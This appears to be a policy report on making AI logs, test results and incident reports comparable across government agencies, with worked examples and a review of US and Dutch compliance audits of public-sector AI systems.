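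FedRAMP proposed that suppliers submit machine-readable evidence or eventually lose their certification. Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity. *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) therefore announced longer deadlines and limited the full requirement to the highest security class. The final rules came out in June. The assessment firm Schellman says they require nearly every document in both human-readable form and JSON, a common text format for structured data, following FedRAMP's published templates. This will make the evidence easier to reuse, but little of it concerns how an AI behaves.

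Converting results from different tools to the same format doesn't make them comparable if the tools define "success" differently. FedRAMP argued in its proposal that nobody needs a single universal format, because computers have converted data between formats for more than 50 years. That is right about file formats, but US law sets a stricter test, defining data as machine-readable only if a computer can process it easily "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost".

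Component inventories list what a system is made of. Two widely used formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. Agency B can use either format to record which model file it runs. Agency A can list the product it uses, but only the supplier can list the product's components. Inventories also do not record how a system behaved on a particular day.

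The UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open testing tools that any agency can use. In the security exercise, the UK institute suggested code that turned different models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard terms. However, two agencies can run the same tool with different prompts, limits and graders. Korea's harness was built on Inspect but still gave different results from Singapore's.

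### A method for making records comparable

None of these building blocks covers logs, tests and incidents together, so agencies need a common record format into which each tool's output can be translated. Whichever central body maintains it could proceed as follows:

1. Define the required fields and their meanings. The ten fields of the minimum audit trail are a reasonable start. Each needs a definition, a unit, a list of permitted values and an example. "Status" should become two fields, one for whether the reply arrived and one for what anybody checked about it.
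2. Write a translator for each tool. This is a small program that reads the tool's output and writes the common record. The agency keeps the original too, so that it can correct a mistranslation later.
3. Mark missing data explicitly. A blank could mean that nothing happened, that nobody recorded it, that the supplier withheld it, that someone removed it for privacy or that the field does not apply. Each needs its own code.
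4. Check every translator against known sample events. The central team might write 50, each with its correct translation, including a timeout, a refused tool call and a conversation that runs past midnight. Staff should also make a few known calls to the live system, because an update can change a tool's output while the translator still passes on saved samples.
5. Give the format a version number and put it in every record. Greptime (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A search for the old name would miss records that use the new one. Existing software keeps using the older conventions by default, so two agencies with the same product can produce different fields because of one setting.
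6. Run a small common test set everywhere, beside each agency's local tests. Every agency should also run the set on one reference model that the central body hosts and never changes. If two harnesses give that model very different scores, at least one harness needs attention.

### Two log events, translated

On 5 May 2026, the tribunal issues version 13 of its appeals guide, which gives the time limit as ninety days instead of the correct sixty. The next day, a caller to each agency asks about the deadline. The table shows the most important fields.

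| Field | Agency A, original | Agency A, common record | Agency B, original | Agency B, common record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format version | Blank | 1.2 | Blank | 1.2 |
| Time | 06/05/2026 14:05 | 6 May 2026, 18:05 UTC, to the nearest minute | 1778091600 | 6 May 2026, 18:20:00 UTC |
| Model version | assistant-latest | Withheld by supplier; product name "assistant-latest" | weights-4be1 | Open model, file hash 4be1… |
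| Retrieved sources | Blank | Withheld by supplier | guide/13 | Appeals guide, version 13 |
| Tool calls | Blank | Withheld by supplier | [] | None |
| Output | "You have ninety days." | "You have ninety days." | "The limit is 90 days (appeals guide)." | "The limit is 90 days (appeals guide)." |
| Reply delivered | status: success | Yes | sent: 1 | Yes |
| Answer checked | Blank | Not checked | status: success | Cites a source; accuracy not checked |

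Agency A's supplier writes dates with the day first, so an American programmer could easily read 6 May as 5 June. Agency B's tool records time as seconds from the start of 1970. A sample event with a known date would expose a misreading of either format before an investigator relied on it.

For tool calls, Agency B's empty brackets mean that its assistant used no tools, while Agency A's blank means that only the supplier knows whether its assistant used any. A translator that wrote "none" for both would record that Agency A's assistant used no tools, which the agency's log does not show.

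### Two test results, with their limits

Two days before these calls, both agencies ran the common test set, which has 40 questions with known answers. They asked each question five times.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| What it tested | The hosted assistant, by queries only; model version withheld | A copy of its own system; model file 4be1… |
| Right, wrong and no reply | 180, 12 and 8 | 184, 16 and 0 |
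| Share right, out of all 200 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Reference model in the same harness | 170 of 200 right | 168 of 200 right |
| Human check of 50 grades | Agreed with 48 | Agreed with 49 |
| Main limit | The supplier may have changed the model during or after the test | The copy may behave differently from the live system |

Agency A's own software leaves out questions that receive no reply, so it would report 180 right out of 192, or 93.8%, and put Agency A ahead. The common rule counts unanswered questions as failures, which gives Agency A a score of 90.0%. Neither agency should claim to be better on this evidence, because chance could easily produce a gap of two percentage points. The reference model's scores are close, which suggests that the harnesses work similarly.

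In the local tests, Agency A asks its assistant about benefits, and Agency B asks about tenancies. Agency B can also attack its model with the filters switched off, which Agency A's access does not allow. The central body should see these results, but because the tests differ, it has no sound basis for using them to rank the agencies.

### One incident report from both agencies

On 8 May, a clerk at Agency B notices the wrong deadline and reports it. The central office asks both agencies to search their records for "ninety days" and "90 days", and combines what they find:

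- **What happened:** Two assistants told people that they had ninety days to appeal. The limit is sixty.
- **When:** From 5 May to 8 May 2026.
- **Scale:** 340 replies at Agency A and 212 at Agency B, or 552 in all. The number of people is unknown, because some may have asked more than once or contacted both agencies.
- **Cause at Agency B:** Confirmed. All 212 records show that the assistant retrieved version 13 of the guide.
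- **Cause at Agency A:** Probably the same. The supplier withholds the retrieved sources, but the assistant gave the wrong deadline in 47 of 50 test questions before staff replaced the guide, and in none of 50 afterwards.
- **Severity:** Serious until the agencies know how many people relied on the answer.
- **Action:** Both agencies have replaced the guide and are contacting the people they can identify. The tribunal is correcting version 13.
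- **Evidence:** The 552 common records, the original logs and Agency A's 100 test replies.
- **Still unknown:** Whether Agency A's supplier changed the model at the same time, and whether other agencies use version 13.

Agency A could find a likely cause with query access alone, but it had to run an experiment to learn what Agency B could read in its own log. If the translator had filled the blank with "no sources", the central office might have concluded that the two assistants had unrelated faults. It would then have had less reason to warn the other agencies that use the guide.

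### What gets lost in translation

Some loss of detail is unavoidable. Agency A records times only to the minute, so nobody can tell which of two events in the same minute came first. Suppose that its content filter rates each reply from 0 to 1, while Agency B's uses "low", "medium" and "high". A score of 0.62 can be converted to "medium", but the exact score can't be recovered from that label. The two suppliers may also define a risky reply differently, which would make even the shared label misleading.

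A common format can also limit every agency to what the least detailed tool records. If the format had room only for what Agency A can see, Agency B would have to drop the guide's version number, the most useful detail in the investigation. The format should therefore allow optional fields, and each translator should come with a short list of what it drops or approximates, which is more realistic than promising that no meaning is ever lost.

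Each agency should replace callers' names with codes before it sends records to the central office. If each agency generates its codes with its own secret key, the central office can't tell whether the same person contacted two agencies. If the agencies share a key, the central office can match those records, but so can anyone who steals the key and the records. For most incidents, separate keys are better, even though they leave the count of people uncertain.

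### What it costs

A common format requires fewer translators than direct translation between every pair of tools. With 12 tools, direct translation in both directions takes 132 translators (12 × 11), while a common format takes 12. Many agencies use the same products, so one translator for a popular assistant could serve dozens of agencies. The central body should publish each translator and its test results.

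Writing a translator probably costs less than maintaining it, because somebody has to recheck it whenever the supplier changes the product. AWS says that organisations using OCSF and AWS managed services can connect a new log source in hours rather than weeks. AWS led the creation of OCSF and sells those services, so agencies should treat this claim as a best case. FedRAMP declined to build software to help suppliers produce machine-readable evidence, saying that it would need several years and at least three to five times its budget. A central AI office that promises to write every translator itself should expect a similar problem. It could instead use new contracts to require suppliers to provide translators, and concentrate on checking them.

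The common test's 200 short questions take little machine time, and a person can check 50 grades in an afternoon. Testing agents takes more machine and staff time. Singapore and Korea each made 360 runs, some tasks took several minutes on average, and people reviewed a tenth of the transcripts.

### Gaming the common test

Once the 40 questions are known, an agency could put the right answers in its assistant's instructions and score 100%, while callers who asked other questions would get the same mistakes as before. Keeping the questions secret helps Agency B more than Agency A, because Agency B can run the test without the questions leaving its own machines, though its staff could still tune the system to pass. Agency A has to send every question to its supplier, which can see the whole set the first time anyone uses it.

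The central body could publish ten of the questions as examples, keep the other 30 confidential and replace some of them after each round. It can write new questions quickly by changing the dates and amounts in old ones. If an assistant gets 98% of the old questions right but only 81% of equally hard new ones, somebody has probably tuned it to the test, deliberately or not. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends a similar compromise, in which evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold material that could enable misuse or contaminate later tests.

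Replacing questions makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next. To allow for this, the central body can run the old and new sets once on the reference model. If the model scores 85% on the old set and 80% on the new one, the new set is harder, and a similar drop at Agency A does not mean that its assistant has got worse.

Agencies will have less reason to cheat on the common test if little depends on their scores. The test is most useful for finding broken harnesses and sudden changes in a product, and neither use requires ranking the scores. If a budget office started to reward agencies for high scores, the test would soon need to be replaced because agencies would cheat on it.

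## Have agencies met the requirements, and who checks?

Some US agencies reported meeting OMB's deadline of 3 April 2026 for high-impact AI. Others missed it or decided that their systems were not high-impact after all. Nearly all the evidence comes from the agencies, and auditors who have examined government systems directly have often found faults that a completed form would not show.

### What agencies reported in April

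By the deadline, each agency had to document the seven practices for every high-impact use or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives details for 15. That is not enough to calculate an overall compliance rate, but it shows how differently agencies responded.

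| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Told reporters that safeguards were in place, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no information about appeals |
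| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Had not met all requirements; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed, until it reclassified both | Exempt after the change |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Not updated | Posted no new inventory and did not reply |

Of the other four, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration published its inventory (the public list of its AI uses) without risk levels.

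The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be right, since most uses of an office assistant don't involve decisions about anyone's rights. But a general-purpose tool is hard to label, because one employee may use Copilot to tidy up an email and another to gather evidence for a decision, as West Midlands Police did.

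Waivers were very rare. FedScoop describes one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Agencies reclassified systems more often, perhaps because that attracts less scrutiny, but there are too few cases to be sure.

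### What Homeland Security and Justice have published since

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. It has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing safeguard information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the new version with January's and finds several changes that reduced what the public can see:

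- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers to not high-impact. It gave no reason in the inventory and erased the safeguard information it had previously entered.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
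- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. January's inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

Other changes were improvements. The department gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database, and the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were open. ICE didn't explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether OMB's rule influenced the decision.

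The department had already relied heavily on the label "presumed high-impact but determined not". In January, FedScoop reported that the department had applied it to ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, on the grounds that ELITE only outputs standardised addresses. That reasoning is weak if officers then use the addresses to find people. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

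A new internal directive, in force since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that these waivers need no independent review, public notice or end date. The directive does not require these safeguards, but waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's requirements for yearly certification and a public summary should still apply to the seven practices. Waivers pose a greater risk to prohibitions that exist mainly in the directive, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance.

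The Justice Department has published less. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported in January that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and that the department had withheld some information from its inventory. The department still had not posted an update by August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI's AI chief said that month that the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in January's inventory. New approvals can wait for the next annual inventory, so the gap is not in itself a breach. The nine high-impact uses are more troubling, because OMB's rule required the FBI to finish the required work on them or stop using them, and the public record does not show that it did either.

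### How classification decides whether safeguards apply

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the fullest official interpretation of "principal basis", the phrase OMB left undefined. On 27 August its director, Scott Kupor, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) includes screening résumés and summarising candidates among these uses, although OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact.

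Kupor's test depends on what actually justifies the decision. Suppose the benefits office gets 1,000 applications for a job, and an AI system marks 600 of them as unqualified. If an official reads the applications and rejects people for reasons found in the applicants' documents, the AI is not a principal basis for the decision and the seven practices don't apply. If the official just approves the AI's list, the use is high-impact, even if the official signs the decision or gives a written reason that merely repeats the AI's.

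OPM had an administrative reason for the memo. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr argues that a personnel officer who tries AI takes the blame if it goes wrong, while others benefit from faster hiring. Agencies had therefore treated any AI in hiring as high-impact and avoided it.

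Kupor also keeps some protections regardless of how an AI use is labeled. Before deployment and periodically afterward, agencies must verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that each hiring action remains auditable, and that rejected applicants can still ask for reconsideration. For résumé screening, agencies must also establish accuracy by sampling.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes the clearer instructions but worries that a tool can strongly influence who gets hired and still not be covered by the safeguards. The memo's conditions partly address this concern, but they depend on officials continuing to do slow work that the AI was supposed to speed up. At ten minutes each, reading 1,000 applications takes 167 hours, or about four weeks for one person.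 *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official no longer thinks such review is sustainable with fewer staff.

If officials' review becomes routine approval, the use becomes high-impact by Kupor's test, but the agency may not notice because continuous monitoring is one of the practices it has skipped. His suggested wording commits an agency to reconsider its decision if audits show that the review isn't working, though agencies don't have to use it. The benefits office could check with little effort by inserting deliberate errors into 20 of the AI's summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

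A week after the memo, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026) reported that the government would test AI interviews on applicants to its Tech Force, a programme that recruits technologists for two-year posts. If an AI system scores an interview and no official can trace the score to the applicant's answers, the use would probably be high-impact under Kupor's test.

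### Who can check, and what they can compel

| Checker | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own reviewer | Only what the agency's rules allow | Senior officials can accept the risk anyway |
| OMB | Inventories, waiver reports and proof of the seven practices | It also wants agencies to adopt AI faster |
| Inspector general | The agency's records, and documents from its suppliers by subpoena | It recommends changes but cannot order them, and the president can dismiss many inspectors general |
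| National audit office (GAO in the US) | Agency records, if necessary by suing | It cannot order changes |
| Legislature | Testimony and documents; it can also change the law or the budget | Formal action usually needs a majority |
| Court | An end to unlawful use, a new decision or the release of records | Somebody with a right to sue must bring a case |

The first check is often the least independent. At the Department of the Interior (2025), the chief AI officer must set up the independent review of high-impact uses and also lead the effort to make the workforce "AI-ready". One person can do both jobs honestly, but a reviewer who finds a serious fault would be reporting it to the department's main advocate for AI.

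GAO's experience shows that an auditor can do little when agencies don't cooperate. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO staff for its 2025 review of federal AI requirements, though the science office commented in writing. GAO had earlier made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025.

Courts have the most direct power but usually act late. In 2020 a court in The Hague ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. US applicants will find it harder to sue over OPM's guidance, because Kupor states that it creates no right enforceable in court. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

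### What auditors found when they examined the systems

The Netherlands has some of the best evidence, because its national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, has tested individual algorithms against a fixed list of basic requirements. The office drew up the list in 2021 in consultation with government bodies, then chose nine algorithms in use at nine organisations. Its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), found that three of the nine met all the requirements.

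Many of the faults were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of the two, the national identity office, could not verify for itself that its algorithm correctly judged the quality of passport photographs. The police had not checked a crime-forecasting system for bias.

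The auditors picked algorithms partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Three algorithms passed, so the requirements were achievable, even for nontrivial tasks. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one of the three decides whether drivers are medically fit. The same release describes the responses of the police and the migration service to the findings as particularly worrying.

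A later Dutch survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered far more systems in much less depth. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems, and for more than half of these they had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. Only 5% of the systems, about 22, appeared in the public register. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, explains part of the problem in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024): organisations rate their own systems, and a "minimal risk" rating spares them some of the requirements. American agencies have the same incentive to decide that a use is not high-impact.

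The Dutch probation service uses an algorithm called OXREC to help predict whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend, and judges and prosecutors receive its advice. In February 2026, it emerged that inspectors had found that the formulas for the two groups had been swapped. The Dutch justice inspectorate calculates that the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, 2026).

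DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports an error rate of 20% and about 44,000 cases a year. It adds that the formulas had been swapped since 2018 and that the system mostly underestimated the risk. Researchers had warned the justice ministry about OXREC in 2020, but their concern was its use of postcodes, which could lead to ethnic profiling. Calculating one invented suspect's score by hand and comparing it with the software's result would probably have exposed the swap.

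The US Justice Department's high-impact uses include PATTERN, a tool with a similar purpose that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. FedScoop, citing the department's inventory, reports that it has been in use since July 2025. The Dutch error is a good reason for an outsider to check PATTERN's scores, though it is not evidence that PATTERN is wrong.

American audits have mostly examined inventories and paperwork. In 2024 GAO looked at the two cybersecurity entries in Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one of them wasn't AI. The department did not verify such entries. Two entries are a tiny sample, but the lack of verification affected the whole inventory. For the system that was AI, the department had not ensured that the data used to develop it were reliable.

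### Does "complete" mean that the safeguards work?

A central body can't tell whether agencies' risk assessments are complete just by counting them. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and GAO found that none of the resulting documents fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure combining how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. The agencies had only 90 days for their first attempt, and Homeland Security's instructions were incomplete.

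Having the right officials and committees is also weak evidence of compliance. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that Homeland Security had already issued guidance, appointed a chief AI officer and set up a task force, but its inspector general concluded that it still needed to do more to govern AI responsibly.

An agency gains little by inventing a gap, so an admission of unfinished work is more credible than a claim of completion. NASA's entry, which lists the independent review as unfinished, is therefore believable on that point. VA's 90 complete entries may all be accurate, but its patient-safety form had no category for AI, so there is some reason to doubt that its monitoring would catch every harm.

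An auditor could test those entries without repeating all of VA's work by picking, say, 20 of the 90 uses at random and asking for the evidence behind each, such as test results, monitoring records and completed appeals. If nine of the 90 had false entries, she would have a 91% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 were accurate, she could say with 95% confidence that no more than 11 of the 90 were false. She would also need to sample the uses that VA had labelled not high-impact, because a wrong label removes a system from the list she is checking.

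### What happens to an agency that fails

The main penalty is switching off the AI, and OMB relies on each agency to impose it on itself. The Dutch probation service stopped using the algorithms after outsiders examined them and published their findings.

Switching off an AI system also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Agencies are more likely to switch a system off if they have a fallback ready.

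M-25-21 sets no funding penalty for agencies that fail to comply, though Congress could. A general budget cut would be a poor penalty, because many agencies blamed a lack of money for missing their logging targets, and an agency with too few testers would have even fewer. It would make more sense to withhold only the money for expanding a system until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards work.

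Publishing findings is the easiest penalty to impose, and it can prompt the others. On 13 February 2026, the day after the probation report came out, a Dutch member of parliament sent the justice ministry written questions about the algorithm. The ministry replied 19 days later and confirmed that the probation service had used it since 2018 (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

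But publication works as a check only if agencies publish and readers can see what has changed. Reporters noticed that Customs and Border Protection had erased its safeguard information only because they could compare two versions of the inventory. OMB could keep every version in one public archive and list the agencies that have missed a deadline, and it wouldn't need the agencies' consent to do either.
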